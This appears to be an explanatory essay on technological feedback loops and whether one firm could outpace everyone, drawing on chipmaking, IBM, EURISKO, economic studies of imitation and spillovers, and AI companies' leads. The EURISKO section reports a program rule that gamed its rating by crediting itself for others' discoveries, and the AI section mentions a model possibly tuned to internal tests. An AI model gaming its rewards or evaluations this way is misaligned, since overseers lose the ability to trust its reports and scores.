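Secrecy could bias the record in the opposite direction. Historians know about Ellis, Cocks and Williamson only because GCHQ disclosed their work in 1997. Other agencies and companies may have found things that nobody has yet rediscovered, and those leads would be longer than any in the table. But a group that used a secret lead the way UberTool planned to would almost certainly have been noticed.

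## How computers came to improve computers across an industry

The microprocessors that overtook Cray's machines came from an industry that uses its own products to design better ones. Engineers design chips on computers, and those chips go into faster computers that engineers use to design larger chips. This is probably the closest any technology has come to improving itself, and it has gone on for more than fifty years without any company pulling away from all the others.

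### From design to chip and back

In 1971 Intel released the 4004, the first microprocessor that anyone could buy. It had about 2,300 transistors (tiny electronic switches), and its designers drew the layout by hand. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors. Drawing the H100 by hand at one transistor per second would take about 2,500 years.

Engineers now begin by using a programming language for hardware to describe what a chip should do. Design software turns the description into a network of logic gates, places each gate and lays out the wiring. Most chip companies license this software from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens.

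The engineers then simulate the chip, because a mistake they discover after manufacture can cost millions of dollars and delay the chip by several months. One of the first widely used simulators, SPICE, came from the University of California, Berkeley, in the early 1970s. The university gave it away, and graduates took it to the companies that hired them.

In the factory, lithography machines use light to print the circuit onto silicon from a patterned mask. The finest details blur, so computers calculate a distorted mask that will print the right shape. In 2023 Nvidia announced software that does this calculation on its graphics processors. It had worked with Synopsys, the lithography company ASML and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia claimed that 500 of its systems could do the work of 40,000 ordinary ones. Nvidia's chips can therefore help TSMC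 make the next Nvidia chips, but TSMC also makes chips for Nvidia's competitors.

| Step | How better computers help | Some of the main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Each engineer can handle more transistors | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens |
| Simulation | Engineers find more mistakes before manufacture | The same firms, universities |
| Factory equipment | Machines position and measure more precisely | ASML, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron |
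| Manufacture | Staff can trace defects and calculate masks | TSMC, Samsung, Intel |
| Finished computers | The next design software runs faster | Dell, HP, cloud companies |

Customers belong in the loop too, since they pay for each round and decide which improvements are worth having.

Each cycle of the feedback loop takes years. A large chip can take two years to design, an advanced chip takes about three months to manufacture, and a new factory takes years to build. Design software that ran ten times as fast would leave most of that time unchanged.

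### How much research each doubling took

An H100 can do more than 60 trillion calculations a second, roughly twenty million times as many as Control Data's 6600 in 1964, although the two machines' operations are not quite comparable. Most of this growth came from the increase in the number of transistors on a chip, which doubles about every two years according to Moore's law. The number doubled 25 times in the 51 years between the 4004 and the H100, partly because the H100 is nearly seventy times as large.

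The doublings took more and more work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that keeping up the two-year pace required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), reporting on an earlier draft, put the decline in the industry's research productivity at about 6.8% a year. At that rate, productivity halves roughly every ten years.

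If the number of researchers rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings in transistor count, each doubling needed about 15% more researchers than the one before. If the industry had kept its staff at the early-1970s level, and research output is proportional to staff, the first doubling would still have taken two years, but the second would have taken 2.3 years and the eleventh almost eight. In 42 years the industry would have managed about ten doublings, so chips would have ended up with about a thousand times as many transistors instead of two million times as many.

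These figures already include the help researchers got from better computers. The tools improved enormously, but the work got harder even faster, which suggests that *k* was below 1. We can't tell how far below from these numbers alone. If each doubling made researchers 10% more productive through better tools, the work must have become about 26% harder each time, and Burtsev's ratio R would be about 0.4. If better tools doubled their productivity, the work must have become 2.3 times as hard, and R would be about 0.8. A chain reaction with *k* below 1 dies out, but progress continued because companies kept adding researchers.

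The feedback loop looks stronger if it includes the money from chip sales. Better chips sold in larger numbers, and chip makers spent some of the income on more research. Counted this way, each doubling led to another about two years later, so *k* was close to 1. But the money came from customers in almost every industry, and the researchers came from universities around the world. So one firm with a fifth of the industry's research could not have produced the same effect alone.

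The estimate of an 18-fold increase may also overstate how far researchers' productivity fell, because it measures their output only by transistor count. They worked on making chips cheaper, more reliable and less power-hungry as well as denser.

### System/360 and the companies around IBM

In the 1960s IBM had a better chance than anyone of keeping the feedback loop to itself. It made its own circuits, wrote software to help design its computers and ran that software on machines it had built. It also sold most of the world's computers.

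IBM's customers found it hard to change machines. *The impact of modularity on the computer industry* (Harvard Gazette, 2000) quotes Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School, who wrote that engineers had to design each new computer "from the ground up". Only new systems could use new technology, so a customer who wanted a faster machine had to rewrite its own programs. According to The Innovation Show, a podcast that discussed Baldwin and Clark's work, IBM sent engineers to a motel in Connecticut and told them to stay until they had solved the problem.

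IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers, in April 1964. Its engineers had agreed on rules for how the parts would connect and which instructions every processor would execute. A customer could start with a small processor, replace it with a larger one, and keep the same programs and printers. Within IBM, separate groups could improve the disk drives and the processors at the same time without consulting each other on every change.

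Baldwin and Clark saw that this kind of design, which they called modular, makes experiments more valuable. Suppose two teams each design all five parts of a computer, and each part has an even chance of turning out well. If the parts work only with others from the same team, the customer buys the better of the two computers and gets about 3.1 good parts on average. If the parts are interchangeable, the customer can choose the better version of each and gets an average of 3.75. With more teams, the customer can choose the best disk drive even if it comes from a company that makes nothing else.

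Such companies soon appeared. In December 1967 twelve employees left IBM's laboratory in San Jose to found Information Storage Systems, which made disk drives for IBM computers. Gene Amdahl, one of the System/360's chief designers, left in 1970 and started a company whose processors ran IBM's software. Each firm could compete with IBM on one part of the computer and rely on IBM, or on other firms, for the rest.

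IBM once held about 90% of the value in the computer industry, according to The Innovation Show, which does not explain how that share was measured. By the mid-1990s the other companies were together worth far more than IBM, and the industry had split into layers, with different firms leading in chips, operating systems and applications. By 2005 the industry included more than 1,500 publicly traded companies.

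Modularity was probably not the only reason. The US government brought an antitrust case against IBM in January 1969, and later that year IBM decided to charge separately for software it had included with its machines, which gave independent software companies a better chance. The System/360 also strengthened IBM before it helped competitors enter the market, and IBM dominated large business computers for decades. Shared design rules made it possible for outsiders to improve the parts, but didn't require IBM to allow it.

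### Inventions made for other purposes

Outsiders also found uses for computers that their inventors had not planned. Bresnahan (2010) traces office computing to machines for scientific and military calculations in an unfinished draft, *Generality, Recombination and Re-Use*. The US Army paid J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly at the University of Pennsylvania to build one, and the mathematician John von Neumann needed computers for work on nuclear weapons.

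Office equipment companies knew what offices needed, but they spent most of their research money on mechanical and electromechanical machines. Bresnahan writes that the head of IBM expected few customers apart from census bureaus and similar agencies, because nobody else did enough arithmetic. After scientists built computers and shared what they knew, IBM combined the new technology with its knowledge of business records.

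Bresnahan explains the delay by what each inventor could know about the others. In his model, an inventor's expected profit is

VλK − r,

where *V* is the value of two inventions that work together, λ is the inventor's share of it, *K* is how likely the inventor thinks it is that both will exist, and *r* is the cost of the research. Suppose *V* is $100 million, λ is 30% and *r* is $10 million. If the inventor puts *K* at 20%, the expected profit is a loss of $4 million, so the project never starts. If someone else then brings the other invention to market, *K* rises to nearly 1 and the same project promises a profit of about $20 million.

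The first use of a technology may therefore be the easiest to foresee rather than the most valuable. Scientists saw at once what to do with a calculating machine, while even the managers of large offices did not think of much of their work as calculation. The same thing happened with personal computers in the late 1970s, when Apple suggested that people use the Apple II for games, teaching, home budgets and controlling burglar alarms. Its screen was only 40 characters wide, which was fine for games but awkward for the word processors and spreadsheets that later made personal computers common in offices.

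IBM learned a great deal from its customers' experiments. A company might write a program to track who owed it money, and later another to help decide which customers should get credit. IBM's competitors often introduced valuable improvements first, and IBM copied them, sometimes after a delay. A company like UberTool, which kept its best tools private, would lose most of these experiments.

Bresnahan does not think a market is always necessary, though. Once IBM understood both the technology and its customers, it could plan a whole system of computers, software and storage by itself. He suggests that Apple did something similar with the iPhone. He also considers the market's roundabout route slow, since someone who had known everything from the start could have got there sooner. UberTool could rely on this only if it knew the best uses of its tools before anyone outside had tried them.

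### EURISKO, a loop inside one program

A program that improves itself does not have to wait for chip factories or customers. Lenat's EURISKO is the best-known early attempt, and it grew out of a problem with his previous program, AM, which explored mathematics. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that AM made about 200 discoveries before its results began to worsen, with the proportion of good new concepts falling from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat had given AM rules of thumb for studying sets, and they worked poorly once it moved on to numbers. In EURISKO he stored the rules in the same form as the other concepts, so the program could change them.

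In the war game Traveller, players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) explains that he typed in 146 concepts from the game and a starting fleet of twenty large ships. The program simulated battles, compared winners with losers and turned the differences into new design rules. After about 1,300 hours of computing, it had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons.

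Many of EURISKO's best ideas exploited loopholes in the game's rules. If a shot hit a ship's crew, the game reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat won the 1981 tournament with this fleet. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, but he won again because some of EURISKO's more general design principles still worked, such as choosing nearly extreme designs.

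EURISKO was much less successful at improving itself. Lenat wrote that its attempts to change the code that controlled it had "always resulted in bugs". It occasionally sped itself up by replacing one test with a faster one, but most such changes were useless or harmful. One of its new rules got almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of other valuable ideas. Lenat eventually had to protect a small part of the code so the program could not alter it. In elementary mathematics, about 500 hours of computing produced 11 new rules that he considered valuable, but none was a powerful rule about sets or numbers.

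Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons also used EURISKO to invent three-dimensional electronic devices for chips, as they describe in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and one device could compute two logical functions at once. Johnson mentions a less practical memory cell that would have worked best on the surface of a Möbius strip. Even if EURISKO had designed a much better computer, it could not have run on that computer until someone manufactured it.

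Haase (1987) rebuilt parts of AM and EURISKO and concluded, in *Discovery Systems*, that a discovery program stalls unless it can use each new concept as material for the next. AM's most important step, from lists of objects to numbers, came from a rule that could not do anything further with the numbers it produced, so AM used the rule only once. Lenat came to blame a lack of common-sense knowledge. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, he called the absence of a database like Cyc "the major bottleneck". Both problems could have held EURISKO back.

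Much of what people know about the program comes from Lenat himself. His 1983 paper describes the fleets in detail. Johnson, a journalist, reported both victories but relied heavily on the paper and on interviews with Lenat. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers had threatened to end the tournament if he won a third time, and he is the only source for that story. In the paper he was still looking forward to the new rules for that July, although the warning could have come later.

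Nobody else could check how much of the work the program had done. Lenat went through its results every morning, deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory and the program 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. He also said the runner-up in 1981 had a similar but less extreme fleet, which that competitor had presumably designed without a program like EURISKO.

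Lenat kept the source code private until his death in 2023. Enthusiasts later found files for AM, EURISKO and the Traveller work in an archive of old Stanford University computer files. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that one user has since run EURISKO with almost no changes. So the program was real and works, but we can't tell from its code how much Lenat's daily corrections mattered. If he had to supply more than half of the effort, the feedback loop was not running on its own.

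### ASML and TSMC

No company took over the whole computer industry, but two became almost unavoidable at one step each. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which chip makers use to print the finest features on advanced chips. TSMC received roughly 70% of the world's revenue from contract chip manufacturing in 2025 and makes most of the most advanced chips. If one firm can outpace all its competitors at a step that everyone needs, the market may be less of an obstacle to UberTool than it seems.

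ASML relied on others to develop its EUV machine, however. It began in 1984 as a small joint venture between Philips and another Dutch company, when Nikon and Canon of Japan were becoming the leaders in lithography. Much of the early research on EUV took place in Japan and in American government laboratories, and from 1997 Intel led a group of companies that paid for more of it. ASML buys its mirrors from Zeiss and its most powerful lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy a combined 23% of ASML and to contribute about €1.4 billion to its research. The three were competitors, but all needed the machine, and there may not have been enough customers to pay for two separate attempts to build it.

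ASML's lead helps sustain itself, because sales pay for research and its engineers learn what to improve next from problems in customers' factories. But there is little sign that this made the research go faster and faster. ASML shipped its first prototype EUV machines in 2010, and chip makers did not use the technology in mass production until about 2019, years later than they had hoped. A better lithography machine also speeds up the design of the next one only indirectly, through better chips, which ASML's competitors can buy too.

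If ASML stopped selling its machines and used them to make chips for itself, it would need factories that cost around $20 billion each and manufacturing skills that TSMC has spent decades developing. It would also lose the income that pays for its research. Even with a monopoly at one step, ASML would face the supply-chain problem that Yudkowsky described for Engelbart.

A monopoly gives its owner, or its owner's government, the power to hold others back. The Netherlands has not allowed ASML to sell EUV machines to China, which has made it harder for Chinese companies to manufacture advanced chips. A country or company can increase its relative lead this way without improving any faster. For UberTool, this could be a more realistic use of a single strong position than trying to do every step alone, but only if the company also had, or could buy, everything else it needed.

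Intel came closer than either of them to running several steps of the loop itself. For decades it designed its own processors, made them in its own factories and led the world in manufacturing technology, and its engineers increasingly worked on computers that contained Intel chips. Then one generation of its manufacturing process, planned for about 2016, did not reach high-volume production until 2019. TSMC had begun mass-producing comparable chips in 2018, with money from Apple and other customers who designed chips but owned no factories.

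## Statistics on imitation, spillovers and team size

Cray's group, ASML and Intel are well known partly because they were unusual. Economists have studied how long ordinary firms keep an advantage by surveying companies about their new products, tracing citations between patents and counting the years before competitors appeared.

### How soon rivals find out

In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic study of how quickly firms learn about their rivals' technology, using data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail what it was and how it worked within about a year after it was developed.

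Those times are the firms' own estimates, and a firm may not notice when a competitor finds something out. *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System* (Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen, 2021) describes the same problem with a 2014 survey of firms in Flanders. In trial interviews, managers found it easy to say whether information had leaked but hard to say how quickly. Of 423 firms, 65% reported that important research decisions had leaked to competitors, but only 82 estimated how long this took. Their average was 15 months, almost the same as Mansfield's figure, although his firms were among America's leading spenders on research and the Flemish ones had 46 employees on average. The internet may therefore have done little to speed up leaks, but the evidence for that is weak because it relies on 82 rough guesses.

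In the Flemish survey, firms with more outside consultants working on their research were more likely to report information leaks. Patents made no clear difference, even though an applicant has to describe the invention in public. Engineers sometimes pass on information themselves. According to von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, they often need unpublished know-how, and the people most likely to have it work for competitors that make similar products. Asking one of them can be much cheaper than solving the problem again.

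Hearing about a technology takes less time than building on it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures the delay before work is cited, and a citation appears only after someone has done new work and published it. The most common delay between firms was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology.

### How long copying takes

Once rivals know about a product, they still have to make their own. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a 1981 study he did with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner of 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the American Northeast. On average, copying a product cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long. Both figures cover everything from applied research to the start of manufacturing and marketing.

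Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, copying took either less than 40% as long as the original development or longer than it. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as the original development, often because the innovator had know-how from years of related work that rivals could not easily get. For 14 products in the study that nobody had copied yet, the innovating firms estimated what copying would take.

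Patents gave only limited protection against copying. Competitors copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years, and the typical patent raised the cost of copying by only 11%. The increase was about 30% for drugs, because without a patent a chemist could work out a new medicine's composition fairly cheaply. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made copying easier by disclosing essential information that the firm was keeping secret.

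On these averages, a firm that spends five years on a product has a 3.5-year lead over a rival that starts copying it on the day it goes on sale. If the rival could start as soon as it heard about the project, 15 months in, its copy would come out three months before the original. That presumably happens very rarely, because knowing what a competitor is building is much less useful than having the finished product to take apart.

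Now suppose the firm releases a new product every five years and the rival copies each one. The rival stays 3.5 years behind, so the firm's lead lasts but doesn't grow. To widen its lead, the firm would have to finish each product in less than the 3.5 years its rival needs to copy one, which means working more than 1.43 times as fast as before. In the earlier formula for *V*, a team with an in-house share of 10% would need private tools that made it more than 5.3 times as productive. With a 50% share, about 1.9 times would be enough. A real firm would probably need a larger advantage, because the rival in this example has no new tools of its own, copies one product at a time and never skips one.

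Competitors also arrive much sooner than they once did. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured how long 46 major new products were on the market before later competitors began to enter. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. They attributed most of the change to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the first firm's cost advantage. Larger markets also contributed to the change. This agrees with Hanson's view that leaks have narrowed the gap between winners and losers over time.

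However, the sample has only a few products for each period, because its 46 products span a century, and all of them were important enough to attract attention later. A competitor that enters after three years may sell something much worse than the original. A review chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies (2012)*, likewise reports that competitors seem to respond faster than they used to. It warns that studies disagree about who counts as a "first mover", and that "first" can refer to a technology, a product or a market.

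Many firms are slow to use a better method even when everyone knows about it. Mansfield found that it generally took more than ten years for all the major American firms in coal mining, steel, railways and brewing to start using an important new technique. A team that adopts its own tools immediately could gain several years from this alone. But firms that started late tended to replace their old methods more quickly once they had begun.

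### Who benefits from a firm's research

Economists measure spillovers by comparing the private rate of return on research, which goes to the firm that pays for it, with the social rate of return, which goes to society as a whole, including that firm. Mansfield and his co-workers estimated a median private return of 25% and a median social return of 56% for 17 industrial innovations, most of them fairly routine. Two later studies, which the US National Science Foundation commissioned to check the result, found median private and social returns of 36% and 70% in one sample and 24% and 99% in the other.

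Studies of this kind depend on which innovations the researchers choose. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) instead uses data on US firms over many years. A firm's research can help others that work on similar technology, but it can also take customers away from firms that sell similar products. The paper separates the two effects by measuring how close firms are in technology and in product markets, since two firms can be close in one and far apart in the other.

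A promising new field can also make all the firms in it spend more and do better, which would look like a spillover. To account for this, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which make research cheaper for some firms than for others for reasons unrelated to how promising it is. Other firms gained more from a firm's research than they lost in customers to it, and the social return was at least twice the private one. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) used data up to 2015 and found spillovers of about the same size as in the mid-1980s, but put the ratio of social to private returns at about 4, up from 3.

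At a ratio of 4, for every dollar that a firm gains from a little more research, everyone else gains three in total. That makes it hard for one firm to capture most of the value of its work, but it does not rule out a long lead over direct rivals, because many of those who benefit may be customers or firms in other industries that use the technology for something else. The ratio is also an average for firms that sell products and take out patents, and UberTool would do as little of either as it could.

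In the 2013 study, smaller firms' research brought lower social returns because those firms worked more in technological niches where fewer others could use the results. A team in such a niche might keep more of what it learns, but like Hanson's firm with an unusual design, it would probably have to make more of its improvements itself.

People take knowledge with them when they change jobs, as Engelbart's programmers did when they moved to Xerox. In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) used more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace how AI workers moved among about 16,000 US companies. Companies became more productive when they hired from firms that had invested heavily in AI, and the benefit was two to three times as large as for older information technology. Nearly all of it came from hiring people who had worked at firms that had few layers of management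 and regularly ran quick experiments. The study covers companies that use AI, most of which do not develop advanced models, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a leading laboratory's secrets would spread.

### The Bell Labs decree of 1956

It is usually hard to tell how much outsiders would have done with an invention if its owner had let them use it. A legal settlement from January 1956 provides some evidence. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran most US telephone service through its Bell System, and its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor in 1947. In 1949 the US government sued the company for shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. The decree that settled the case required Bell to license all 7,820 of its existing patents, about 1.3% of US patents then in force, to American companies without royalties.

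Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, treated the decree as a natural experiment. Bell's patents were already public, so the decree gave outsiders no new information and only let them use the inventions freely. The researchers matched Bell's patents with other companies' patents of the same age, in the same technical field and with the same number of earlier citations, then compared how often other inventors cited each group before and after 1956.

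Citations to Bell's patents rose by about 17% relative to the others. The increase came entirely from outside telecommunications, much of it from small and young companies. In telephone equipment, Bell was still by far the largest customer and bought mainly from its own manufacturing company, so a free patent did little to help a competitor find buyers. The decree also kept Bell out of most other businesses, so it was no threat to companies there.

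The comparison comes close to isolating the effect of having many users instead of one owner, because the inventions stayed the same. The effect was moderate, and might have been larger if Bell had not already been licensing some of its technology, including the transistor, for a fee. A company that kept its tools secret would shut outsiders out more completely than Bell had. Citations measure the number of later inventions but not their value, and the study does not show whether Bell's own research sped up or slowed down as a result.

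### Small teams and disruptive work

The best-known statistical claim in favour of small teams comes from Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*. They examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014, and checked whether later work cited each one alone or together with the earlier work it built on. A work cited alone has in a sense replaced its predecessors, while one cited alongside them has probably developed an existing line of research.

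The disruption score is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c),

where *a* is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only the references. Suppose *a* is 40, *b* is 10 and *c* is 50. The score is then 0.3. If *a* and *b* change places, it is −0.3, even though the paper has just as many citations. The highest possible score is 1 and the lowest is −1.

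Small teams scored higher on disruptiveness. As teams grew from one member to 50, the typical paper fell by about 70 percentiles in the ranking, the typical patent by 30 and the typical software project by 50. The pattern also held when the same scientist worked in teams of different sizes, so differences between the people who choose small and large teams don't fully explain it.

Critics have focused on the score. Papers now have more references than they used to, so a later work is more likely to cite at least one of a paper's references. That lowers the paper's score without making the research any less original. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The Disruption Index Suffers from Citation Inflation*, found that the relationship between team size and the score was very small after adjusting for such effects, and that it turned positive for teams of eight or more. The choice of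 project also affects the score. Building a particle accelerator takes a team, and a paper that uses one to confirm an existing theory will usually cite the papers that proposed the theory.

Even if the original result is right, disrupting a field is very different from outpacing it. A paper gets a high score only if many other people read it and build on it, so a team that kept its discovery secret would have no score. Within a year, readers of a disruptive paper may overtake the team that wrote it. A field with thousands of small teams should also produce more disruptive work than any one of them, so the result supports Hanson's market as much as UberTool.

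The teams in these data are also groups of co-authors, and a large company can contain hundreds of them. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, studied whole companies. The 108 firms in the sample accounted for about half of US industrial research spending. In most industries, the largest firms did more than their share of basic research but less than their share of research aimed at entirely new products and processes. This leaves smaller firms some room to reach a new product first. But the figures measure spending, and a company can spend heavily on new products without inventing a good one.

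### How often technology jumps

A small team could gain a large lead in a single step if progress were lumpy enough. Citations are Hanson's main statistical evidence that progress is usually less lumpy than that. In his conversation with AI Impacts, he said that the few most-cited papers receive a relatively small fraction of all citations, and that the distribution looks much the same in every academic field. He also mentioned records of the best locomotive in service at each date since about 1800. Speed and energy efficiency did not improve perfectly smoothly, but the biggest jumps make up only a small part of the total improvement.

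Citations are a weak measure of how far an idea moves a technology forward. A paper that makes a whole approach possible may get only ten times as many citations as one that adjusts it slightly. Hanson acknowledged that fields might differ in some deeper way that citations do not show. If citations are distributed the same way in every field, that may reflect how academics choose their references more than how their fields advance. The locomotive record is better evidence because it measures performance, but it follows only the best machine from any builder, so a smooth trend could hide a large gap between the best builder and the second best.

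AI Impacts has also searched for sudden jumps in technology. Its researchers worked out how fast a measure such as the length of the longest bridge had been growing, then calculated how many years of progress at that rate a new record represented. For example, if a record had grown by one metre a year and then rose by 150 metres at once, the jump would be equal to 150 years of progress. They found ten jumps that were clearly equal to more than a century of progress, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. The ten included the giant steamship Great Eastern in 1858, the George Washington Bridge in 1931, the first nuclear weapons in 1945 and a new kind of superconductor in 1987.

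The search found very large jumps, but it can't show how common they are, because the researchers looked mainly at cases that they or their readers already suspected of being jumps. Whether a technology counts as a jump also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons raised the energy per kilogram of explosive by as much as thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate would have, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar.

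A jump also didn't necessarily help its makers stay ahead. The Great Eastern was far larger than any earlier ship, but it lost money carrying passengers, and its owners could not use it to build a better ship. Jumps like this often come from someone deciding to spend much more than anyone had before, which a small team can seldom do.

### Leads in strategic races

Governments have spent heavily on technologies that they expected to give them power over their rivals. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists when different countries first achieved several of these. The table below gives the first and second country in five of the races, with the approximate time between them.

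| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 3 weeks |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 years |

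Some of these gaps depend on definitions. The Soviet device of 1953 got only part of its energy from fusion and did not use the two-stage design that the United States had tested. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb in November 1955, which would make the gap three years.

The leads did not grow from one race to the next. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, but eight years later it launched the first satellite. Both countries had huge budgets, and each could see much of what the other had achieved, since satellites pass overhead and nuclear tests leave traces in the air. The table is therefore better evidence about races between two well-funded rivals than about a small company that nobody is watching.

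The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb and also paid for Fermi's pile in Chicago, was concentrated but large. It is the most tempting example for someone who believes in UberTool, because it worked in secret, took a weapon from theory to use in a few years and gave one country a monopoly. But it employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion at the time. Most of the money went on the factories that produced enriched uranium and plutonium, and only about 4% went on the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bombs.

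The project's in-house share, as used in the earlier formulas, was very high because it did most of the world's work on the bomb during the war. Companies such as DuPont built and ran large parts of the project under contract. But the project started from open science. Chemists in Berlin had published the discovery of fission in January 1939, and physicists in several countries had quickly confirmed it.

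The United States kept its monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years after the design leaked. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. Soviet engineers still took until August 1949 to build the reactors, produce the plutonium and test the weapon, so the American lead in those years depended more on factories than on knowledge.

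## Leads and research speed at AI companies

AI companies train their models on huge numbers of chips, so a leading company may be ahead simply because it has more computing power, rather than because it has better techniques or private tools like UberTool's. Chips may account for its lead as factories did for the American lead in atomic bombs.

### How long a company stays in front

Test scores in the Epoch Capabilities Index give a rough record of which company has led and when. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, examines the index company by company. In mid-to-late 2024, the industry's best score began to rise about twice as fast, around the time of the appearance of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. Nearly all of the change came from OpenAI, whose models overtook the others and stayed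 ahead for a while.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showed no such change in 2024. Its scores started rising about twice as fast in late 2025, and it then overtook OpenAI. So accelerating roughly a year earlier did not give OpenAI a lasting lead.

By late November 2026 OpenAI had released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer thezvi called it the latest frontier model and thought it intelligent, but found it worse than its predecessor in many practical ways and kept using mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A week earlier, in *AI #196*, thezvi had noted very positive feedback on Google's Gemini Neon. These are one person's impressions, but they suggest that the three companies were close enough that their ranking depended on the task.

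Public rankings leave out models that companies use internally but have not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had at least three such models in 2026, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and finished training them between July and October.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) used a published graph to estimate how far Anthropic's unreleased models were ahead of its public ones. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public Claude models of the same date. Anthropic's scores were rising by about 29 points a year, so the gap was worth about three weeks of progress. The user guessed that each pair came from the same underlying model, which would explain the small gap. Model 4 had no public counterpart, so Anthropic's hidden lead may have been longer by October.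 But this is a lead over Anthropic's own customers, and its rivals may have unreleased models too.

One larger jump came in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff could use before anyone else. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have used more computing power on it than its earlier trend implied, since leaked information described a new, larger tier of models. In that case, later models might return to a slower pace of improvement. Anthropic may also have tuned the model to its own internal tests, which would make the jump look bigger than it was.

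Faster progress also makes the same capability lead shorter in time. A follower five points behind takes four months to reach the leader's current level if it gains 15 points a year, but about two months if it gains 29.

### Computing power and company technique

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of computing power from that of technique. They collected data on 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025, including their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They estimated the computation used to train each model as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data.

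Their equation has one term for each possible source of a better score:

Y = β₀ + β log(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here *Y* is the log-odds of a correct answer, corrected for guessing, and *c* is the amount of computation. The term δ is the progress all developers shared by a given date, ν is a particular company's advantage, and ε is whatever was specific to one model. Ten times as much computation raised *Y* by 0.79, enough to raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%.

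The equation also shows how much extra computation would match the gains from better technique. Between the first and last periods in the data, shared progress added about 0.69 to *Y*, which has the same effect as multiplying computation by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. A developer in early 2023 would therefore have needed about 7.5 times as much computation as a typical developer in late 2024 to get the same result.

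Mertens and colleagues then compared the best model near the start of the period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best near the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, and the computation rose about 5,000-fold. They also compared two models that both scored just over 15%: Google's Flan UL2, the first to reach that level, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B, the smallest to do so. The table shows how much each source contributed to the change in *Y*.

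| Source of the change | Best model, start to end | Model just over 15%, first to smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company technique | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| The individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, computing power could account for the whole improvement. It explained 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, and the paper puts its share there at 80 to 90%. Technique mattered more below the frontier. By the end of the period, major developers needed only a fiftieth as much computation to reach the 15% level, and company technique and shared progress contributed about equally to this reduction. A follower can therefore match an old result with relatively few chips but needs far more to match the newest one. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company is likely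 to stay dominant without better access to computing power than its rivals.

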